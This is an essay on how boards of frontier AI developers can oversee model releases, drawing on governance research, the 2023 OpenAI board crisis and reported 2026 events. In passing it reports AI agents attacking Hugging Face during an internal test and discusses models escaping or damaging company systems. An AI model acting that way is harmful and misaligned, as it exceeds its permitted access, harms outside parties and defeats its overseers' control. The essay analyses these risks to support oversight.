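Statistical studies can cover many companies at once, though most have difficulty separating cause from effect. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, including the experience of the board's risk committee and the standing of the chief risk officer. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. The result is encouraging, but a cautious bank may both appoint strong risk managers and avoid bad loans, so closer oversight may not have caused the better results.

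A law that forces companies to change gives researchers a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to rules requiring a board risk committee at bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets, and a chief risk officer at those with more than $50 billion. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, first published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in 2019) compared companies that had to make these changes with companies that did not, before and after the law. It also compared companies just above and just below the size thresholds. It found that neither the committee nor the risk officer had a causal effect on risk.

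This is the best available evidence on whether creating a committee makes a company safer, and it is discouraging. It gives reason to doubt that simply having a committee helps. But the study measured financial risk, not product safety, and a board that sets up a committee because the law requires one may give it little to do. The study also did not test committees with their own staff and a veto over releases.

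Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. New committees accounted for the difference, which faded as they became established. Boards may create committees when they are already in trouble, or new committees may uncover breaches that would otherwise have gone unreported. Similarly, if an AI developer's new safety committee is effective, the number of known incidents will probably rise in the first year, and directors who treat that as failure will discourage people from reporting.

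### Where AI differs

Boeing's directors oversaw a product with settled standards and decades of accident investigations behind it, and they still didn't catch the door plug hazard, even though a plug needs only four bolts and anyone who looks can count them. Frontier models have few such standards. But an AI developer can record every test run automatically, so a missing record is easier to detect than it was at Boeing's Renton factory, provided someone outside the testing team compares the runs with the logs.

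AI releases are also more frequent. Boeing's safety committee met about every six weeks. If a major AI model appears every 110 days, a committee on that schedule would meet two or three times per model. Boeing's directors were also monitoring the production of many copies of a design that the FAA had already certified. An AI committee has to monitor the models already on sale and judge a substantially new product at each release. Boeing's arrangements are therefore a better guide to monitoring existing products than to judging new ones.

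The largest difference is the regulator. The FAA could ground aircraft, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank from growing, and the FTC could return with a stricter order. These agencies must be responsible for some of whatever the reforms achieved, so the boards' own contribution looks larger than it was. No federal agency licenses frontier models. California's agreement with OpenAI comes closest, but it relies on the company's own committee to order a halt. A developer's board would therefore have to act as the backstop itself. The FAA refused to lift its cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's repairs, and Larkmoor's board could likewise restrict its own models after a serious incident until it was satisfied with the fixes.

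## What is lost when a board takes on management's decisions?

A committee that can refuse a release also affects the many releases that would have done no harm. Managers may tell directors less and put in less effort, directors have less time for other work, and customers wait longer. Economists have measured some of these effects at ordinary companies and described others only in mathematical models. No study appears to have measured them for frontier AI, so any estimate of their size at an AI developer relies partly on judgment.

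### Shared responsibility

Suppose Larkmoor's committee approves a release, and two months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The chief executive says the directors read the evidence and voted for the launch. The directors say management wrote the safety case. Both are right. Each side also had some reason to be less careful before the launch, because the other was checking.

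The evidence that boards behave this way comes mainly from people who advise them. In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, Maciejko, de Jong and colleagues (2026) write that some boards approve AI projects without enough scrutiny because no director wants to be the one who slowed things down. They recommend that the board set explicit limits and that one named executive answer for each high-impact system. They cite no study of whether this arrangement works, but it is compatible with a board vote. Larkmoor's chief executive can sign the proposal and lose her bonus if the evidence was incomplete, regardless of how the committee voted.

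Directors who approve a release also later judge their own work. American law bars a public company's outside auditor from keeping the company's books, because the auditor would then be checking its own entries. A release committee has a similar conflict when it considers withdrawing a model it approved, since any report of harm reflects on its vote. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had approved restarting the tests before the Hugging Face breach, it would now be investigating its own decision.

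There seems to be no direct evidence on how well directors judge releases they voted for. Even a board that stays out of release decisions has to judge its own choices after an accident, because it chose the chief executive and set the limits. A board can reduce this problem by assigning the investigation to directors who did not vote on the release, or to an outside evaluator.

### What managers stop saying

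A manager who expects directors to interfere can protect himself by telling them less. Adams and Ferreira modeled this mathematically in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005; final version 2007). In their model, a company has to choose one project. The manager knows which group of projects is worth studying, and the directors have the expertise to find the best one in that group, but only if he tells them which group it is. He prefers a slightly different project from the one that suits the shareholders, and he values being in charge.

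If the CEO shares what he knows, the directors give him better advice, but they also become more likely to take the decision themselves. An independent board does this more readily than a friendly one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good advice is worth 10 to him and control is worth 100. If confiding in a friendly board raises his chance of losing control by 5 percentage points, his expected loss is 5, so he talks. If confiding in an independent board raises it by 15 points, his expected loss is 15, so he keeps quiet. In the model, he tells the directors everything up to a certain degree of board independence and nothing beyond it. A board past that point gives worse advice and, because it knows less, also steps in less often than it would if he had talked.

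Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is friendlier to management. That would be a poor remedy for an AI developer, because its worst mistakes would harm outsiders, and the model leaves out their losses. Adams and Ferreira also present no data to support the model, and they concede that it would be hard to test how much information managers share.

Their analysis of separating the board's advisory and monitoring roles is more useful here. In the model, a manager speaks freely to directors who only advise him, provided they pass nothing on to the directors who monitor him. Larkmoor could ask some directors to advise on strategy and keep them off the release committee. The committee would then hear less from management and depend on its own staff to read the test records. Those records contain the test results, but not a manager's private doubts about the quality of the tests.

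### Advice and innovation

The more time directors spend monitoring managers, the less they have to advise them. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, tested this on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1998 to 2006. They counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, 48% of S&P 1500 companies had such boards in 2000 and 61% did in 2011.

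These boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, gave executives less excess pay and allowed less manipulation of earnings. But their companies made worse acquisitions. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), an early version of the study, reports that their shares returned 1.5 percentage points less when they announced a deal. Company value, measured by comparing a firm's market price with the cost of its assets, was about 2 points lower for simple businesses and about 12 points lower for complex ones.

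The companies also spent less on research and development and won lower-quality patents. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2010), an online summary by Faleye and colleagues of their research, explains that a chief executive takes big risks only if he thinks the board will support him through an expensive failure, and that intense monitoring can destroy that confidence.

These companies mostly chose their own boards, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach's survey of board research suggests that many such studies capture how companies select directors as well as the directors' effect. Faleye and colleagues adjusted for this, but *Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) has a stronger test because it uses changes in regulation. Companies that moved to independent boards won more patents and more total citations. However,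 they concentrated on crowded and familiar technologies, and the extra citations went mainly to incremental inventions. The two studies' findings differ on whether innovation falls, but both suggest that managers under an independent or watchful board prefer safer projects.

At a frontier developer, some of that caution would be welcome, since a familiar training method is easier to test than an unfamiliar one. But research on new safety methods is also risky, so a chief executive who wants to avoid failure might avoid that research too.

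The study by Faleye and colleagues is good evidence that directors' attention is limited, but weaker evidence about what a release committee would do to a company, because none of the committees they studied made decisions about products. In the early version of the study, company value was higher where more independent directors sat on none of the three committees, provided those directors had served for more than a year. This suggests that Larkmoor would be wise to keep some experienced directors off its release committee.

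### Managers' initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board that doesn't understand a proposal usually does best to approve it, so management has real authority while the board has only formal authority. If the board studies the choice itself, it takes real authority back, but managers then have less reason to study the choice.

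In the model, the board and management look for the best project at the same time. The board's study succeeds with probability E, and the board then picks its favorite project. If only management's study succeeds, management proposes its own favorite and the board agrees. The manager's favorite project is worth b to him, and his effort e is the probability that his study succeeds. His effort matters only when the board has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so his marginal gain from effort is (1 − E)b. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of effort general, but if it is ke²/2, the marginal cost is ke. The manager chooses the effort at which marginal gain equals marginal cost, e = (1 − E)b/k.

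With b = 1 and k = 1.25, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the manager's effort, e, from 0.64 to 0.32. The directors are then three times as likely to understand the decision, but the chance that at least one side is informed, 1 − (1 − E)(1 − e), rises only from 71% to 73%.

The last two columns of the table show the company's expected gain, on a scale where the board's favorite project is worth 100.

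| Board's chance of success (E) | Manager's effort (e) | At least one side informed | Gain if management's favorite is worth 90 | Gain if management's favorite is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 72.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 66.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 69% | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 73% | 71.5 | 66.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 83% | 82.9 | 81.6 |

Directors who get involved only a little leave the company worse informed than directors who stay out. With these numbers, the company knows more than it would without their involvement only if their studies succeed more than 75% of the time. Involvement also changes which project the company picks, and whether that helps depends mainly on how far the two sides' interests differ. If management's favorite is worth half as much to the company as the board's, more involvement always helps the company. If it is worth 90% as much,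 involvement makes the company worse off until E passes about 0.6, even before counting the directors' time.

At Larkmoor, the manager's effort would include the company's own safety testing. Managers may search less hard for problems if they expect the committee's testers to find them. The committee can offset this by refusing any proposal backed by too little testing, because managers then benefit from their effort however much the directors already know.

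The model leaves out the main reason to have a release committee, which is that a release might do serious harm. Aghion and Tirole assume that neither side's favorite project harms the other, so an uninformed board risks no harm by approving one. Suppose that one in a hundred of management's favorites would do damage worth 50 good releases, or 5,000 on the table's scale, and that directors who have studied a decision never choose such a project. Every project they approve without understanding it carries an expected loss of 50. If the board stays out, management's favorite goes ahead unexamined 80% of the time, and the 72.0 in the fourth column falls to 32. If E is 0.6, an unexamined favorite goes ahead only 13% of the time, and the 71.5 falls to about 65. Even if the directors' own choices were dangerous half as often as management's, the result would be about 50, so avoiding a small chance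 of very large harm would still outweigh the loss of initiative.

A board can also gain from its formal authority without studying a project itself. Aghion and Tirole point out that if management can prove what it knows, an uninformed board can withhold approval until management shows that the project is not harmful. This is the economic reason for asking for a safety case before a release. This approach requires proof that directors can verify, which Larkmoor's directors do not have while their two teams of testers disagree.

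### Delay and liability

If a new model appears every 110 days, Larkmoor's 30-day review takes up more than a quarter of the time between models. Much of the review can overlap with management's own testing, so the real delay may be shorter. The only measurement of slowness in this research comes from acquisitions, which took longer to complete at companies with intensely monitoring boards. Those acquisitions also turned out worse, so the extra time did not obviously lead to better decisions.

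Directors who want to avoid delay may stop checking properly. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to urgent decisions, where each day of study costs a day's profit. Suppose an AI model will be on sale for 110 days and management's choice is worth 90% of the board's. Ignoring interest, the directors should study the proposal only if they have more than about an 8% chance each day of learning which choice is better. If the AI model will be on sale for three years, a chance of 0.8% a day is enough. A fast release schedule therefore pushes even conscientious directors toward approving proposals without studying them, unless they also count the harm a bad release could do to outsiders.

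Liability is harder to assess. The business judgment rule can make approving a launch legally safer than ignoring one if shareholders sue. Directors are not ordinarily liable to victims outside the company merely for holding a seat, but American law can hold people personally responsible for wrongs they take part in, and a director who voted for a launch took a larger part in it than one who read about it afterward. Aghion and Tirole noted that a growing number of legal specialists wanted courts to consider who really controls a decision. On that view, directors who concentrate on a few activities should bear more liability for them.

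Companies can usually cover much of directors' risk from lawsuits with insurance and promises to pay their legal costs. The remaining risk could still distort their votes, because only an approved release might have identifiable victims. A committee that worries mainly about lawsuits will refuse too many releases.

### Consent without management in Germany

Under German law, a management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints, dismisses and supervises the managers. The supervisory board may block some decisions but may not run the company itself. Nobody may sit on both boards, according to the vehicle maker Daimler Truck.

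The Stock Corporation Act bars companies from giving management tasks to their supervisory boards. However, the company's articles or the supervisory board must list types of transactions that need the board's consent. On the six-level scale, this is prior approval for a limited list of decisions, with a ban on directing the work. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to override the refusal, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Shareholders cannot take up a management question on their own initiative. A Delaware board, by contrast, may both require prior approval and direct the work.

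One consent rule in the act has a precise trigger. A listed company needs its supervisory board's consent for a deal with a related party, such as a major shareholder, if the deal is worth more than 1.5% of the company's fixed and current assets. Board members with a conflict of interest may not vote. The act also addresses blurred responsibility. Managers who breach their duties remain liable to the company even if the supervisory board endorsed their actions, and supervisory board members owe a similar duty of care.

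Adams and Ferreira quote a 1997 description of the flow of information from managers to supervisory boards as "sparse" in many German companies. A 1998 law then required managers to report on corporate planning. In *The German Supervisory Board on Its Way to Professionalism*, Lieder argues that this and later reforms gave supervisory boards a significant role in fundamental decisions, although he thinks many are still too large and would limit them to twelve members.

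A developer could copy the list and the ban on directing the work. The appeal to shareholders would suit it less well, because shareholders gain from a release and the people the release might harm have no vote.

### When "fingers out" works and when it fails

All these losses support the maxim "noses in, fingers out". When directors ask hard questions but leave decisions to managers, the managers keep talking to the board and putting in effort, and everyone knows who is to blame if a decision goes wrong. Giunta and Suvanto warn that directors who know little about AI may either oversee it badly or intrude on management's work. Teaching these directors about AI reduces both risks, and giving them more power without that knowledge reduces neither.

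Maciejko, de Jong and colleagues compare AI risk to a bank's credit risk. Good banks make some risky loans, but they charge more for them and hold reserves against losses. The analogy shows when the maxim works. A bank makes many loans, sees which ones fail, and can survive a bad year. If its managers lend badly, the board finds out and replaces them, and the next managers lend better.

If a board learns that a model is dangerous only after customers have copies, replacing the chief executive cannot get the copies back. A developer also could not hold large enough reserves to cover a public catastrophe.

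A defender of the maxim can rightly reply that directors are worse judges than managers, and that making a decision permanent doesn't make it easier. But a committee that checks irreversible steps doesn't have to be better than managers at choosing products. It only has to hold a proposal until the evidence is good enough, and a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release.

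### Dividing the decisions

A veto can let harmless proposals go ahead without waiting for prior approval, but its value depends on how easily the company can undo what it has started. Aghion and Tirole analyze a similar arrangement, in which a manager may act without permission and the superior can stop the project later at some loss. The superior intervenes only when the stakes exceed that loss, and the power to intervene is worthless if the project can't be reversed.

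Prior approval is therefore worth the delay when the expected cost of relying on a veto exceeds the cost of waiting. That expected cost is the chance that a launch is dangerous, multiplied by the sum of the harm done before a veto takes effect and the cost of reversing the launch. Suppose waiting costs Larkmoor $5 million per launch, one launch in 50 is dangerous, and directors would spot the danger equally well under either rule. If the model runs on Larkmoor's own computers and a late veto would cost $50 million in harm and refunds, the expected cost is $1 million, so a veto is better. If customers receive copies and a dangerous model would do $2 billion of damage, the expected cost is $40 million, so prior approval is better. A price change with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 million of harm has an expected cost of $50,000, which is probably less than the value of the directors'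 time, so managers should set the price themselves.

In the 1980s, General Electric's corporate office divided its attention in a similar way, according to an account that Aghion and Tirole cite. It left mature businesses to managers with strict budgets and bonuses, and stayed closely involved in aircraft engines, aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Safety is likewise harder for an AI developer to measure than sales and costs, which is another reason to leave commercial decisions to managers and involve directors in safety decisions.

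| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Giving outsiders copies of a model | No | Management, with the committee's prior approval |
| First internal use of a much more capable model | Perhaps not, if the model damages or escapes the company's systems | Management, with prior approval |
| Restarting a test after a model has escaped from it | Perhaps not | Management, with prior approval |
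| First outside access to a much more capable model | Access yes, harm no | Management, with prior approval |
| Wider access to a model the committee has approved | Mostly | Management, subject to a veto |
| Accepting a new kind of customer, such as an army | Usually, at the cost of breaking a contract | Management, subject to a veto |
| Prices, features and ordinary sales | Yes | Management, within the board's limits |
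| Ordinary research and product plans | Yes | Management |

The committee should keep the list short and stick to it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who overrules subordinates only on important matters can earn a reputation for restraint, which protects their initiative on other matters. Each extra item also takes time that directors need for the dangerous ones. The list can change as the company gets better at undoing its decisions. If Larkmoor shows in a rehearsal that it can cut off every customer within an hour, and its next model is only slightly more capable than the last, a veto may be enough for that release.

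## Can a board make a refusal hold?

A list of decisions that need the board's consent is useful only if managers, staff and investors accept a refusal. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back four days later, which showed how much a board's decisions depend on people outside the boardroom.

### Four days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's six directors had more power than almost any others in business. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so investors could not vote the directors out or sue them for losing money. A majority of the directors could also dismiss Altman for any reason.

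At noon on 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, told Altman on a video call that he was fired. According to Fortune (2023), the board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chair, and he quit the company that day. The public announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

The first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, campaigned for Altman's return. The second, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, Good Morning America reported. It also promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. About 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati was the first to sign it, although she had complained to the board about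 Altman's management, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Sutskever signed it too. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, examines who stood to lose money from Altman's dismissal. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and they were about to sell some of it at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A stake worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for about $2.8 million. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of such sales and considered valuing the equity at zero. Microsoft also had a stake, and it supplied OpenAI's computers. Altman once told an interviewer that without Microsoft's servers OpenAI's work would be "effectively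 paralyzed".

In Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman instead credits the support to having brought together people with the same mission. Both explanations could be true, and the directors also gave people little reason to take their side. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he repeatedly asked the directors what had happened and got no meaningful answer. He called their handling of it "amateur city" and denied pressing them to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, though Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026) reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return. Nadella also said he had been very worried that the staff would leave en masse (The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*), though Microsoft's own job offers had made leaving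 easy.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors removed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because of a safety concern. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. They had acted quickly and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilize the company. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dispute the review. According to The Decoder, they pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI had not shared the full report even inside the company.

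The episode is relevant to disputes about releasing a model, even if the review is right that it was not one itself, because dismissal is the threat behind any veto. A chief executive who expects the staff to leave with him if he is dismissed has less to fear from a board that refuses a launch.

Toner told The Verge's Decoder podcast in November 2026 that she would "of course" do it again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether Altman is trustworthy, she said people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that she wants other structures that involve more people (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026)). Her reasoning also implies that people should not depend on four directors.

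### Amoral drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose social commitments that their shareholders may support. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by dumping waste in a river. One shareholder would pay $1,000 to save the river if the choice were hers alone. But she has one vote in a million, so the expected value to her of voting to save it is a tenth of a cent, and she takes the $10. If the others reason the same way, the bid succeeds. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore dump the waste before a bidder appears. Many of them also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximize share value.

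Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar, but the Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. Both gave equity to employees and to the large technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as shareholders do, but can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees with a large stake gain more from a successful gamble than those on salary alone, who would prefer a stable employer.

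The chapter's account of events inside OpenAI is openly speculative. It also cites contrary research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. These companies do fairly well commercially and seem better able to keep to their missions. But probably few of them have depended as heavily as OpenAI did on several hundred people whom a richer company was ready to hire immediately.

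Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, is more pessimistic. According to Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review, Tallarita thinks that hiring Altman and his team would have let Microsoft in effect buy OpenAI without paying its owners. The same could happen to any company whose people can take their knowledge to a less restricted one. A company that could never escape its own restrictions would also raise less money than rivals that left investors some hope of profit. Corporate governance deals with surprises by giving somebody the right to decide how to respond, and that right is useless if the surprise is an AI system that nobody can switch off.

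### The releases held back in 2026

The events of 2026 don't fit the strongest version of these arguments. OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, while preparing a share offering that stood to make its staff richer. Staff did not revolt, and people with valuable equity, including OpenAI's own researchers, were asking for caution.

They may have had selfish reasons as well as good ones, since an accident just before a share offering could cost them more than a few weeks' sales. The waits were also cheap by OpenAI's standards. *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) was already calling Astra "just-released" on 4 September, three days after the company rated it "Critical". Altman said that month that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).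 The delays are consistent with that, but management chose them itself. Amoral drift predicts trouble when waiting becomes expensive, and there is no public case of a board holding back a model worth billions against its managers' wishes.

The 2026 evidence suggests that a board's refusal of one model for a stated reason has a good chance of holding, particularly when the company's own testers agree with it. Such a refusal puts a month or two of revenue at risk, whereas dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the staff's entire stake in the company.

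The testers' position therefore matters. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed also feared it might go back on a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies. If a board's refusal depends on cautious employees to hold, the board becomes easier to overrule when the company loses them.

### Rules that a board can rewrite

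Directors can also weaken their own rules before any case arises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 in favor of more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had similarly argued that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

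The board approved changes to the policy, so the people bound by the pledge could release themselves from it. Critics of self-regulation had long expected this. Tallarita, writing for ProMarket about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said no mechanism holds directors to their promises of social responsibility. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals show how risky self-policing is. But Tallarita also thinks no serious competitor could operate under too many fixed constraints, which is close to Anthropic's defense.

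The strength of that defense depends on the danger. Holding back a model does little to prevent criminal misuse if a rival already sells an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because criminals will use the rival's. Holding back does more to prevent accidents, because a developer that stops removes its own share of the risk even if its rivals continue. Suppose four developers each run a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model during their own tests. The chance that at least one does is 3.9%, and it falls to 3.0% if one developer stops. Anthropic's pledge concerned training, where accidents matter most, so the argument from competition is weaker there than it would be for releases.

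A board can make it harder to loosen a limit without ruling that out. Larkmoor's board could require public notice of any relaxation of its 5% limit and apply the looser limit only to models whose training has not yet begun. Directors could then correct a foolish limit but could not loosen it to let through a model that had just failed.

### Rivals, antitrust and internal tests

Developers could keep rivals from going ahead by agreeing to wait together, but American antitrust law restricts competitors' agreements to hold back products. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement. If public statements are the only evidence, the claim looks weak,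 because companies that reach the same view separately have not made an agreement. But even a weak suit is expensive to defend, and it gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage talks about restraint.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but it is much less likely to cover a joint promise not to sell a product.

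A single board's refusal avoids the problem as long as its directors reach it independently. Larkmoor's committee should give reasons based on its own tests and never make a refusal conditional on a competitor also refusing.

Refusing a release also leaves the model inside the company, where it can still harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Marcus notes that OpenAI had shut down some internal guardrails for the test, and thinks the incident was therefore not quite as bad as it seemed, but it still harmed Hugging Face. A veto over releases could even make internal risks worse, because managers who can't sell a model have a strong reason to recoup its cost by using it for research. The committee should therefore specify, when it refuses a release, whether staff may keep using the model, and for what.

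### What could back the board up

The table compares six ways of supporting a board, or partly replacing it, against the four things that can defeat a refusal.

| Remedy | Staff or investors revolt | The board loosens its own rules | Rivals release anyway | Harm during internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports of refusals | Helps if the reasons are convincing | Makes the change visible | No help | Helps only if reports cover internal use |
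| Protected terms for directors | Helps a little | No help | No help | No help |
| Staff pay tied to safety | Weakens the motive | No help | No help | Helps if incidents reduce pay |
| Enforcement by attorneys general | Helps a little | Helps where an agreement fixes the rule | No help | Mostly after the event |
| Outside testing | Gives the board evidence to show staff | Makes a weak rule easier to spot | Helps only if every developer takes part | Helps if testers see unreleased models |
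| Government power to block | Helps, since a domestic rival faces the same rule | Helps, since the board cannot waive it | Helps within the country | Helps only if the law covers internal use |

*Public reports.* In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Ellen Aprill says it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to make so little public. Tallarita wants AI developers to be as open as listed companies about their ownership, pay and major contracts, and reports of refusals would be a natural addition. A board that has to publish its reasons might also prepare them in time. Nadella and Shear both asked OpenAI's directors for reasons in 2023 and didn't get good ones. A report could tip off attackers or rivals, but a summary that leaves out technical detail would address that. It is harder to answer the objection that directors may avoid refusals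 that would hurt the share price, especially for Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November.

Fixed terms and guaranteed legal costs would help a director who comes under personal pressure. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. But most of the 2023 directors left even though investors had no power to remove them. Such protection also keeps bad directors in office.

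*Pay.* The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. This directly addresses the motive behind the 2023 revolt. But whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests an outside referee. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Experience with pay tied to environmental and social goals is discouraging too, since companies tend to set targets that executives nearly always meet.

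In 2024 Tallarita described state attorneys general as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. The two who negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 did better than he expected, and California has since sued the company. Private enforcement has done worse. A jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). At Anthropic, the chapter notes, the company and its larger long-term shareholders can sue the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they would probably not sue trustees who let through a dangerous and profitable model.

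OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, replies that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A board with a veto is one such tool. Testers also need access, and two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed say independent audits aren't going well (Roose and Newton, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, 2026).

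Hassabis has proposed giving testers more authority through a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Most of its board would be independent, and it could withdraw a developer's certification. Amodei supported the idea in August 2026. Companies do sometimes rate their own models as high risk. OpenAI rated a model "high" in February, before the safety researcher Adam Gleave joked in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) that under voluntary commitments no model ever seems to be high risk by a company's own tests. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" within weeks of his remark. But even when a company rates a model honestly, it still decides what to do about the rating, and certification would change that.

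In November 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases. Tallarita had already called for legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards, with company boards helping only during the transition. A legal block would do most to prevent a repeat of 2023, because employees would gain nothing by moving to a competitor covered by the same rule.

The details could leave such a power almost unusable. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticizes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Before the government could halt a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have to take a detailed case to a single court in Washington and prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would owe the regulator no deference. An order would expire after 45 days,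 so stopping a project for 110 days, roughly the time between major models, would take an order and two renewals, with the whole case proved again each time. The draft would also bar states from halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin is campaigning against the bill, but the provisions he lists are specific. Some have a sensible purpose, because officials could use an easier power to punish a company they disliked.

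A licensing system might also entrench the companies that are asking for it. Bogen's group warned in September of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that keep new competitors out. If the required tests cost $50 million a model (an invented figure), a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on each release, and one with $100 million would spend half. Legislators could reduce this problem by covering only models above a high capability threshold and charging fees in proportion to revenue, but a small company that reached the frontier would still need permission from an agency whose staff had learned the subject from its largest competitors. An American block also would not affect a model that a Chinese developer had already published for anyone to copy.
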